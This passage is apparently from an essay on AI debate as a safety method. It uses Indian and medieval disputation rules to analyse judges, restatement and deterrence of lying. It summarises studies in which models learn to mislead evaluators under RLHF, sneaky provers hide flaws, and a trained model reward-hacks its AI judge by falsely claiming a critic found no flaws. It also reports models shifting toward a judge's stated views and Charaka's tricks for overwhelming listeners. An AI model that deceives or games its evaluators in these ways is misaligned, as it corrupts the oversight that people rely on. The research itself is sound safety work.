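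Modern theorists of argument have a similar rule. *The Pragma-Dialectics of Dispassionate Discourse*, which compares early Nyāya with modern theory, quotes it as a ban on formulations that are "insufficiently clear or confusingly ambiguous". The Nyāya rule adds a practical test of clarity, because listeners only have to admit that they are lost and don't have to analyse the speaker's words.

A disputant is also defeated if he can't repeat an argument that his opponent has stated three times and the assembly has understood (5.2.16). Vidyabhusana calls this ground "silence", but the Sanskrit term, *ananubhāṣaṇa*, means not repeating something after someone. The rule makes sense because a person who can't say what he is refuting probably isn't refuting it. A separate ground, "ignorance", applies to a disputant who hasn't understood an argument that the assembly has understood. The *Charaka Samhita*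 has a similar rule about statements made three times before a knowledgeable assembly.

These rules use the assembly to decide whose fault a misunderstanding is:

| Assembly understands | Opponent understands | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nobody yet |
| Yes | No | The opponent |
| No | No | The speaker |
| No | Yes | Nobody, as the rule is worded |

The last row describes the likely situation in a debate between superhuman systems. Two copies of one model should usually be able to follow each other's arguments even when the judge cannot, so the rule as worded would not penalize the speaker. Bob could pretend that he couldn't follow Alice's argument either, and he would have a strong incentive to do so, because she would then lose.

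*Indian Logic Part 03* mentions only the audience in its summary of the rule, and designers of AI debates would do better to adopt that version. Alice would then lose whenever the judge still couldn't follow her after three attempts. This would stop her from winning by being obscure, but she would also lose when her argument was correct and no person could follow it.

### Charaka's advice for unequal debates

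The *Charaka Samhita* discusses debate (Vimānasthāna 8) because physicians learned by arguing with each other. According to Asokan (2008), in *Philosophy of Charaka-samhita*, Charaka thought that discussion removed doubts and improved a physician's skill, and that an opponent might reveal a treasured secret teaching. In friendly discussion, learned colleagues speak frankly, and nobody fears defeat or takes pride in winning. Charaka uses the word *vāda* only for hostile debate, which he divides into jalpa and vitaṇḍā. This is nearly the opposite of its meaning in the *Nyāya-sūtras*.

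Charaka says that before a hostile debate, a physician should judge whether his opponent is superior, equal or inferior to him in learning, memory, eloquence and composure. He should also study the assembly, which may be learned or ignorant, and friendly, indifferent or hostile. Charaka's first piece of advice is never to debate a superior opponent, and never to debate before a hostile assembly, even an ignorant one. This rules out most of the 18 possible situations.

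Charaka then explains how to beat an inferior opponent quickly, as Prets translates:

- If he is unlearned, quote long passages of scripture at him.
- If his theoretical knowledge is weak, use sentences full of difficult words.
- If he can't remember long sentences, string many of them together.
- If he lacks presence of mind, repeat the same words with a different meaning.
- If he lacks confidence, embarrass him.
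- If he is easily frightened, frighten him.

Asokan reports that a physician debating before an ignorant assembly that is friendly or indifferent should use complicated sentences, look cheerful, ridicule his opponent and give him no chance to speak. If the opponent uses an unusual word, the physician should tell him that nobody ever uses it. Charaka also recommends winning the assembly's confidence beforehand and persuading it to choose a subject that the physician knows well or that his opponent will find hard. When the debate opens, the physician pretends that the assembly is choosing freely.

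A speaker who strings together quotations that nobody can follow should lose under the Nyāya rule about unintelligible speech. But Charaka expects him to win before an ignorant assembly, presumably because the listeners will take their confusion as proof of his learning. The rule works only if listeners who don't understand are willing to blame the speaker.

Charaka aimed most of these tricks at the opponent. They would be much less effective against another copy of the same model, which can reread long sentences and doesn't get flustered. But the judge forgets the start of a long passage, gets lost in technical terms and tires, so a debater rewarded through verdicts has a reason to use the tricks on the judge.

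Charaka's physician also had learned assemblies around him, even if he avoided some of them. A man who fooled villagers with an invented quotation could still meet people who knew the text. If every human assembly is unlearned compared with the speaker, the other debater is the only learned listener left. It has to catch what a learned assembly would have caught, such as a false quotation, and show the judge the error in a way the judge can check.

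### AI persuaders and lay audiences

Hackenburg and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how AI systems perform before ordinary audiences. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI system. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

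The experimenters gave the human persuaders considerable help. The elite debaters chose the ten policies, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a £1,000 top prize. In a later experiment, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion beyond control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
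|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching didn't make the debaters significantly more persuasive, and no individual debater's estimated effect was as large as the AI's. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a judge in an AI debate gives a verdict straight away, so the immediate effect is the relevant one.

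In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The canvassers had to work by text, which may not have suited them, and people might behave differently with more than a pound at stake.

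The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation in its long replies, compared with about 12 when the experimenters limited it to human length and speed. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). A strict Nyāya assembly could have ruled against the AI for saying too much.

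Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot, so these listeners would not have complained that the speaker was unintelligible.

None of this shows whether truth beats falsehood when both sides are equally persuasive. As a rough model, suppose a debater's skill moves the judge by s, and having the true side adds t. In a debate between two copies of one model, the true side's advantage is

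(s + t) − s = t.

Hackenburg and colleagues show that s is large for AI systems, but debate depends on t. They found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, which suggests that t is small when nobody objects. An opponent could increase t by showing the judge which claims are false. In Khan and colleagues' debates about stories the judge could not read, persuasion helped the true side more, but the judge could rely on verified quotations.

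### Fluent arguments for wrong answers

Penalising unintelligible speech gives debaters a reason to be clear, but a clear argument can still be false. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that a standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can make models better at producing clear but false arguments. RLHF trains models on people's preferences, usually through an automatic score that predicts their approval.

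The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They used two different scores for the story answers. One imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments about these stories, and the other imitated general preferences between chatbot replies. They scored each program by whether it passed two simple tests, because human evaluators tended to write only a few simple tests. People then had three minutes to check an answer with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to check a program.

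| Task and training score | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific score | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general score | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' answers had barely become more accurate. With the task-specific score, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. On the stories, the models had learned to pick or invent supporting evidence and to defend wrong answers with consistent but untrue arguments. An intelligibility rule wouldn't have caught these arguments. It might have helped a little with the programs, which became harder to read and better at passing simple tests.

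The result shows that a model can learn to mislead people without anybody intending it to. It doesn't show that debate would fail, because the evaluators had little time and no opposing debater to help them. AI judges have similar weaknesses, and *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that superficial cues can sway them.

### Training for arguments that a weaker judge can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train for clarity and resistance to deception together, using school mathematics problems with known answers. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at checking them.

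The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned reward for incorrect solutions that did so.

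The aim was for the verifier to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject every incorrect one, however cleverly a prover presents it (soundness). This standard is stricter than intelligibility, because a judge can follow an argument and still accept an incorrect solution.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people became better at checking the helpful solutions. This is encouraging, because the prover had trained only against a small model. But the flaws in the sneaky solutions became subtler, and people became worse at spotting them, although that test was a pilot with design problems. A developer who trained a model this way would also have a good tool for teaching deception.

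The gap between the verifier and the prover also mattered. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too limited for the job. A verifier as large as the prover also did badly, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes more easily. Training a superhuman system to be clear to people might fail in the same way if their abilities are too far below its own.

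Training for clarity also reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the mathematics problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. The solver learns to get the right answer. The translator then rewrites each solution so that a weaker model can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. In their experiment, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single prover trained in roughly the earlier way was right 22.3% of the time.

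The translator also has to deal with the solver's mistakes, which made up 43% of its answers. Kim and Lee reward it for making a correct answer convincing and penalise it for making a wrong one convincing. When a translation keeps the solver's answer and scores above average with the verifier, its reward is

(2c − 1)v,

where v is how far above average the score is, and c is 1 if the solver was right and 0 if it was wrong. A convincing translation of a wrong answer therefore loses points. This is a sensible design, but it requires known answers during training, as did Kirchner and colleagues' method. Neither can be applied directly to questions that nobody can answer yet. Kim and Lee also used small models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

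### Repeating the argument back

The Nyāya rule on restatement would be easy to add to an AI debate. Before replying to Alice, Bob would have to state her argument in his own words. The judge could then see whether he had changed it, often without needing to know whether the argument was true.

Suppose Alice says that for every patient there is a dose that works. Bob restates this as "one dose works for every patient" and refutes it by showing that patients need different doses. A careful judge with no medical training can notice the switch here, but would probably miss it in a long proof full of unfamiliar terms.

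Alice could help by saying whether Bob's version is fair. But if Bob loses whenever she rejects it, she'll reject every version. A better rule would make her quote the words that differ and explain why the difference matters. The judge would then compare two short passages, which is usually easier than judging the whole argument.

Bob will seldom fail the test outright, because he is a copy of Alice and can nearly always repeat what she said. In a human debate, failing to restate an argument showed that a disputant could not follow it. Between equal AI debaters, the rule mainly prevents misrepresentation and gives the judge a second explanation of the argument. Bob has little reason to make that explanation persuasive, but if he leaves out an important step, Alice can quote his restatement to show what is missing.

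The judge is the person most likely to be out of their depth, so designers could ask the judge to restate each argument before giving a verdict, and ask both debaters whether the restatement is right. Since the debaters want opposite verdicts, an error that helps one of them gives the other a reason to object. If both accept the restatement, the judge has probably understood what each side is claiming. Their agreement is better evidence of this than the judge's own feeling of having understood. People in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also had that feeling when their partners told them things that weren't true.

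This would need testing, and it would still test only comprehension. Many of Wen and colleagues' evaluators could probably have summarised the model's argument for a wrong answer quite accurately and would still have approved it, because they had trouble finding what the argument had left out or made up.

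## Public disputations and reputation as a penalty

Charaka's physician could bluff his way through a debate in one village and then leave, but a master of theology in thirteenth-century Paris lived among the people most likely to catch him bluffing, and most of them would still be there the next term.

### Questions about anything

From around 1230, the Paris theologians held public sessions called *quodlibeta*, from the Latin for "about anything". Classes stopped shortly before Christmas and Easter, and the masters took questions from the audience on any subject. The master chose the question in an ordinary disputation, but here anyone could choose it, including a rival who wanted to embarrass him.

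Many masters also put their answers in writing. A twentieth-century catalogue lists about 325 recorded quodlibeta, containing more than 6,000 questions. Critics could attack a written answer for years, and several Dominicans wrote replies that copied the form of the original, usually to defend Thomas Aquinas. A master who answered carelessly therefore risked his standing with students and colleagues on the day and long afterwards.

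But people lose standing for saying what others believe to be false, and the others may be wrong. In 1277 the bishop of Paris, Étienne Tempier, condemned 219 propositions and threatened to excommunicate anyone who taught them. After that, a master had a good reason to avoid those propositions even if he thought they were true.

### Debating before a king

Indian kings sponsored debates and sometimes offered large prizes. In a story from the *Bṛhadāraṇyaka Upaniṣad*, King Janaka promises a thousand cows, with gold tied to their horns, to the most learned Brahmin present. The sage Yājñavalkya has the cows driven home before anyone questions him, so the other Brahmins take turns trying to show that he doesn't deserve them. One challenger, Śākalya, fails to answer a question Yājñavalkya asks in return, and Śākalya's head shatters.

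A royal patron could also ruin a debate. In the *Questions of King Milinda*, a Buddhist dialogue, the monk Nāgasena agrees to talk to the king only if they debate as scholars do. He says scholars refute each other and admit mistakes without getting angry, but kings punish anyone who disagrees.

The Chinese monk Xuanzang had a patron of this kind. In the 640s King Harsha arranged for him to defend his school of Buddhism before a great assembly at Kannauj. According to a biography by his disciple Huili, Xuanzang offered his own head to anyone who could find a flaw in his argument, and in 18 days nobody did. But Harsha had heard of a plot against Xuanzang and had announced that he would cut out the tongue of anyone who spoke against him, so the silence of Xuanzang's opponents was hardly evidence that he was right.

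### When a lie is worth telling

Suppose a lie brings a speaker a gain g, the chance that somebody exposes it is p, and exposure later costs him L. If he cares only about the expected result, the threat of exposure deters him when

pL > g.

Take a master who invents a quotation to get out of a difficulty. Escaping is worth 10 to him, in any unit, and a name for forgery would cost him 100. If his listeners have a 3% chance of catching him on the day, his expected loss is only 3, so the lie pays. Now suppose that he has to publish his answer and that ten rivals read it over the next few years, each with a separate 3% chance of catching him. The chance that at least one of these eleven checks exposes him is

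1 − 0.97¹¹ ≈ 28%.

His expected loss is now about 28, so he does better to admit that he is stuck.

Reputation can therefore make up for a weak audience, but only if somebody can catch the lie later. If the speaker is so much more capable than his critics that each check succeeds only one time in a thousand, eleven checks expose him about 1.1% of the time. The penalty for exposure would then have to exceed 900 to deter the same lie. If nobody can ever catch him, p is zero and no penalty is large enough.

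### Tortosa

The inequality also applies only if the penalty falls on the liar. In 1413 Benedict XIII, one of three rival claimants to the papacy, summoned representatives of Aragon's Jewish communities to a disputation at Tortosa, in Catalonia. The communities tried unsuccessfully to avoid it. Benedict's physician, Gerónimo de Santa Fe, a convert from Judaism, argued from Jewish texts that the Messiah had already come. The disputation lasted 69 sessions and ended in December 1414.

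Gerónimo always had the last word, and the rabbis risked an accusation of heresy whenever they answered him. When they asked for a free debate, the organisers told them they were there to be instructed. Gerónimo relied on rabbinic passages that the friar Ramon Martí had published in the thirteenth century. The rabbis said these were forgeries and asked to see the original manuscript, but nobody produced it. Scholars have long disagreed about whether the passages were genuine.

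Even if Gerónimo had known that they were forged, he had little to fear. His opponents couldn't make him show the manuscript, so p was close to zero, and his patron was presiding, so L was too. The rabbis faced a large L for giving a good answer. One of them, Astruc ha-Levi, told the assembly that a defeat would prove only that the speakers were inadequate, not that their faith was false. He said that they were far from home and losing their property, and that their families were suffering. Gerónimo replied that their fear proved they were wrong, because the Bible speaks of testifying before kings without shame.

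When the subject turned to the Talmud, most of the rabbis said that its sages would have known how to defend it but that they themselves did not. Benedict claimed victory, and in 1415 a papal bull forbade Jews to study the Talmud. Dozens of public sessions had not helped establish the truth, because the Christian side could demand evidence from the rabbis but not the reverse, and only the rabbis could be punished.

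### Scoring one debate at a time

An AI debater could be as safe from later exposure as Gerónimo was, without anybody intending it. If a developer scores each training debate separately, by the verdict alone, the debater keeps its reward even if somebody discovers a lie a week later. L is then zero, so the threat of later exposure doesn't deter lying.

Exposure before the verdict still matters, because it can lose the debate. Suppose a debater wins 50% of its debates by arguing honestly. If it lies, it wins 70% of the debates in which its opponent misses the lie and none of those in which its opponent exposes it. If the opponent exposes the lie a quarter of the time, lying wins

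0.75 × 70% = 52.5%

of debates, slightly more than honesty does. A scholar whose colleagues caught him lying in a quarter of his disputations would soon have no colleagues willing to dispute with him.

One reply is that training is also a repeated process. The model has no reputation to protect, but every verdict changes the model. When a lie loses a debate, training makes similar lies less common in later versions, even if the model doesn't care about its future.

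This is true, but training selects only against lies that *this judge* catches. As a toy model, suppose a debater starts by using honest arguments, crude lies and subtle lies equally often, and that these win 50%, 10% and 70% of the time. Each round of training multiplies how often the debater uses each tactic by that tactic's win rate, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. After ten rounds, the crude lies have almost vanished, but subtle lies are (0.7/0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 29 times as common as honest arguments, and the debater uses them about 97% of the time. It may well look more honest than it did at the start, because the lies that were easiest to notice have gone.

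Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, make a more general argument about training by reward. They say that a reward can teach a rule only by putting a price on breaking it, like a speeding fine, and that training charges the price only when it registers a violation. Their example is an email agent that negotiates a deal and must keep its client's messages private. One version of the agent never discloses them, while another discloses them whenever this would help and nobody would notice. Three things can happen:

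- Training would register a disclosure. Both versions keep quiet and earn the same reward.
- Training scores the deal but would miss a disclosure. If only a disclosure can save the deal, the second version closes it and earns more.
- Training doesn't score the episode at all. The two versions behave differently, but this has no effect on training.

Training therefore never favours the version that always complies, and sometimes favours the second version. Baum and colleagues claim that training pushes models towards the second version, and pushes harder the more it rewards finishing the task. They don't claim that every trained model ends up that way.

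Debate improves on the training in this example by rewarding an opponent for noticing violations. But the opponent gets that reward only if the judge believes the accusation. If the judge can't follow the explanation, training proceeds as if no one had noticed the lie, even if both debaters can see it plainly.

A developer could restore L by auditing some debates after the verdict. If experts re-examine one debate in 50 and always find the lie, a penalty of more than 50 times the gain will deter it. If they find it only half the time, the penalty must be more than 100 times the gain. This might work well for lies that experts can find with enough time, but it can't deter lies they would never find.

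Baum and colleagues also point out that random audits still deter violations only through the risk of a penalty, which a large enough gain can outweigh. For rules that no gain should override, they recommend making violations impossible where developers can specify those violations in advance. Software that verifies quotations already blocks invented ones, but it can't block false claims in general, since that would require identifying which claims are false.

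Reputation is only one of the things that keep people honest. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that AI systems are not constrained by the social norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate work to people. A human expert can go to prison for lying to a court or lose a career for lying to an employer. Voudouris and colleagues want research on the weaknesses of human supervision, such as biased judgement, limited attention and lack of expertise. This would mostly raise p in the inequality. Raising p is probably a better use of effort than raising the penalty, since a developer can set whatever penalty it likes but can't simply decide that judges will notice lies.

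### What a novice can go by

A judge who can't follow the arguments might still have other reasons to trust one debater more. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other third-party appraisals, interests and biases, and track records.

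Goldman's five kinds of evidence mainly help a novice judge the experts. The novice could instead judge the question itself, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this "extremely unpromising" because experts know so much more. AI debate tries to make it workable by narrowing the dispute until a novice can judge what is left. Goldman's kinds of evidence matter most when the narrowing fails.

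Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if a novice can't find out whether it is true, and *exoteric* if a novice can. Even when two experts make only esoteric statements, a novice may notice that one of them answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is a fair but inconclusive sign that the first knows more. Quick and smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because coaching can produce them. It is a mistake to rely on a speaker's manner, and Gerónimo made an extreme version of it when he treated the rabbis' fear as proof that they were wrong.

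Goldman's novice takes a better performance as a sign of greater expertise, and greater expertise as a sign that the debater is more likely to be right. Two copies of one model have the same expertise, so this reasoning doesn't work for them. One copy may perform better because it has the true side, which supporters of debate hope is easier to defend, but also because the judge already favoured its side or because it spoke last.

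### Debaters arguing against their own beliefs

Another possible cause is that a model argues better for what it believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They put each question to four AI models five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, leaving 145 of the 300. The models debated each other in three turns of about 200 words each, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

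All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they had said they believed, and the same was true in consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

But Carro and colleagues also asked GPT-5-chat to compare single arguments that another model had written for and against its own belief. GPT-5-chat tended to prefer the arguments against the belief, which it rated as clearer and more relevant. The researchers suggest that lying may produce more elaborate stories, as it often does in people, though they aren't sure this applies to AI systems.

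The judge's own opinions might explain both results. In debates where both sides wrote at once, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, even though the debaters changed. If it shared many of the debaters' opinions, which seems likely for models trained on similar text, a debater arguing for its own belief was usually defending what the judge already thought, and could win with the worse argument. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that sincerity makes a debater more convincing. It also can't show whether the true side won, because the questions had no agreed answers.

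Two other findings are more worrying for a judge who relies on performance. When the debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had a significant advantage in five of the six pairings. When the experimenters described a judge who disagreed with a model's stated belief and then let the model choose a side, it often took the judge's. Models rarely switched without that description. They adapted to the judge much as a prudent courtier would have adapted to Harsha, although they did not risk losing their tongues.

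### Agreement among copies

A novice can also ask whether other experts agree. Goldman shows that this helps only if the second expert would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. Suppose that X and Y both believe a claim H. Once the novice has taken X's opinion into account, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that H is true by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

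Suppose the novice starts with even odds and X is right 80% of the time. X's opinion raises the odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Y's agreement then multiplies the odds by the chance that Y agrees when X is right, divided by the chance that Y agrees when X is wrong. If Y is as reliable as X and makes mistakes independently, that ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so the odds become 16 to 1, or about 94%. If Y believes whatever X believes, the ratio is 1 ÷ 1, and the novice stays at 80%. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y agrees with X 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong.

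Goldman's example is a guru whose followers are, intellectually, "merely his clones". AI developers can copy a model at almost no cost, so a debater could produce a thousand copies of itself as supporters in a few minutes. Their agreement might rule out a random error but, as with juries of similar AI judges, would do little to rule out a mistake they all share.

Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who was trying to disagree. Goldman says that a second expert's opinion can add evidence if that expert has considered the first one's reasons and looked for ways to defeat them. If Bob would win by finding a flaw in Alice's claim, searches for one, and still concedes the point, his concession is better evidence than the votes of a thousand copies that had no reason to look. It still isn't independent evidence, because Bob may have the same blind spot as Alice.

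### Credentials, interests and track records

Credentials are even less help to a judge deciding which debater to trust. Goldman treats a degree or licence as a form of agreement, since the people who award it have judged that the holder knows the field. A model's closest equivalent is its scores on standard tests. These may show that it is competent, but they can't help a judge choose between two copies of the same model, because both have the same scores.

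People's interests can be strong evidence of how far to trust them. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company funding. A novice who knows that only one of two experts has drug-company funding can reasonably trust the other more. But AI debate is designed so that neither side is disinterested. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what people should do in this situation, when all the experts may be biased or have interests that differ from theirs, and suspects that it is the usual one.

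Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He imagines an astronomer predicting that people in Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone alive in 2000 could check the prediction, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to check it by looking up. Someone who keeps making correct predictions like this must know something, even if novices never learn how they make them.

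AI systems can build up track records much faster than astronomers can. If a system answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its error rate on questions of that kind is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions, again without a mistake. The record is no reason to favour one copy of a system over another, but developers could record how often the whole arrangement of debaters and judge reaches the right verdict. They could then work out how much to trust its verdicts on similar questions.

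A master's reputation followed the same man from one disputation to the next, but a developer can retrain a model overnight, and the old record may then be a poor guide to the new version. Some answers also can't be checked until it is too late. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned AI system before anyone catches the mistake. People would then discover the mistake through the damage it caused.

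A record can also mislead if the model can tell which answers people will check. People will watch every eclipse an astronomer predicts, but a model will face both checkable and uncheckable questions, and it can be accurate on the checkable ones and careless or dishonest on the rest. Developers can catch a model lying by hiding questions with known answers among the others. But as Baum and colleagues argue, honest answers count in the model's favour only if it couldn't tell which questions were tests, and this becomes harder to ensure as models get better at recognising tests.

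## Google DeepMind's debate training and the effects of self-play

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, describes how Google DeepMind trained a language model through debate. The judge was a weaker model than the one it judged, and it had no memory of earlier debates, so it could not take a debater's track record into account. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly, in this case by fooling the judge.

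### One model in two roles

The model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both Alice and Bob. Alice solved problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, and Bob read Alice's solution and wrote a critique. Both could reason privately before writing. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then decided without an answer key whether Alice's final answer was correct. Training did not change the judge.

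The judge voted eight times on each debate, and Alice's reward was the share of votes she won. Suppose six of the eight votes go to Alice. Then

Alice's reward = 6/8 = 0.75, and Bob's reward = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

If a sharper critique of the same solution wins two more votes, Alice and her critic each get 0.5. The calculation doesn't depend on whether Alice is right. If those six votes were for a wrong answer, training would still encourage her to write more solutions like it.

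Averaging repeated votes mostly reduces the effect of luck. If each vote independently has a 75% chance of going to Alice, the average of eight typically differs from that figure by about 15 percentage points, compared with 43 for a single vote. But if the judge makes the same mistake every time, averaging won't correct it.

The experimenters knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they also trained a baseline model that faced the judge without Bob and a second model that they rewarded for matching the true answers. The second model gives a rough idea of the best result that training could have achieved.

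### Accuracy and the judge's reliability

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on problems held back from training |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. In absolute terms, that is about two percentage points, from four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak really is higher than the baseline's. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

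The difference after the peak was more important, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop the baseline at the right moment. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising, whereas with him it stayed close to its peak. Debate took longer to reach peak accuracy, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

To track the judge's reliability, the experimenters used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

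MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one that guesses has an MCC of about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. If the judge approves 63 of the right answers and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, its MCC is 0.69. If Alice learns to get 24 wrong answers approved instead of 6, her total approvals rise from 69 to 87, but the judge's MCC falls to 0.14. In the experiment, MCC fell steadily in the baseline but held up for much longer with debate.

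One baseline problem shows how Alice fooled the judge. A boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, in order, and a secretary types whichever is on top when there is time. By lunch, the secretary has already typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? Alice answered 2⁷ = 128, because each of letters 1 to 7 might or might not be left, and assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed before the others. The right answer is 704, since the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. Alice's solution also claimed that "Bob can't find flaws" and that the judge found the logic clean, although there was no Bob in that run. The judge approved the answer.

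About 90% of her solutions contained this kind of impersonation by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written reasoning also shrank during training, from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a real Bob, Alice's late solutions did not show these tricks, although she still took shortcuts. In one debate she had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers, and she calculated it at a point that no three positive numbers could produce. Bob explained the error within the 100-word limit, and the judge worked through the algebra and ruled against Alice. In another, the judge rejected an objection that Bob had invented to a correct solution.

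Two simpler remedies didn't work. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the model learned to fool the judge faster than in the baseline. When Alice had to write short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, so Bob evidently contributed something that clearer presentation couldn't.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

Bob's standard instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded. His reward was one minus Alice's, so agreeing with her lowered his reward. When the experimenters instead told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice, he ended up behaving the same way.

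This makes his objections less informative. Suppose 70% of solutions are right, and Bob objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. A judge who knows only that Bob has objected should lower the probability that Alice is right from 70% to 37%. If Bob objects to everything, the probability should stay at 70%, and the judge has to get all its information from what he writes.

A human audience would soon learn to discount a critic who always objects. The judge couldn't learn this from experience, so the experimenters warned it in its instructions that Bob, the critic, looks for flaws even in correct solutions. The warning works a little like a bad reputation, but it would count against an honest critic as much as a dishonest one.

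In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. A post by the same team adds that Alice's accuracy collapsed, and that Bob has a clear advantage because he writes after seeing her solution. Alice has to anticipate every critique, since Bob needs to find only one that works. Once she loses no matter what she writes, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so training can no longer teach her to prefer the right ones.

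The experimenters then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob in proportion to the excess. All three limits gave similar peak accuracy. Under the 150-word limit, Bob's critiques became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated the debate.

The 150-word limit is a drawback when an error takes longer to explain. Bob can reason privately about a subtle flaw for as long as he likes, but he may not have room to show the judge why it matters. Indian rules against saying too much had a similar drawback, although a disputant could make up for it in his next turn.

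Another experiment suggests that Bob was better at recognising whether a solution was correct than at explaining why. The researchers fixed Alice and trained only Bob, this time using the true answers. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when they rewarded him for doing so correctly himself, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this may have been because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade.

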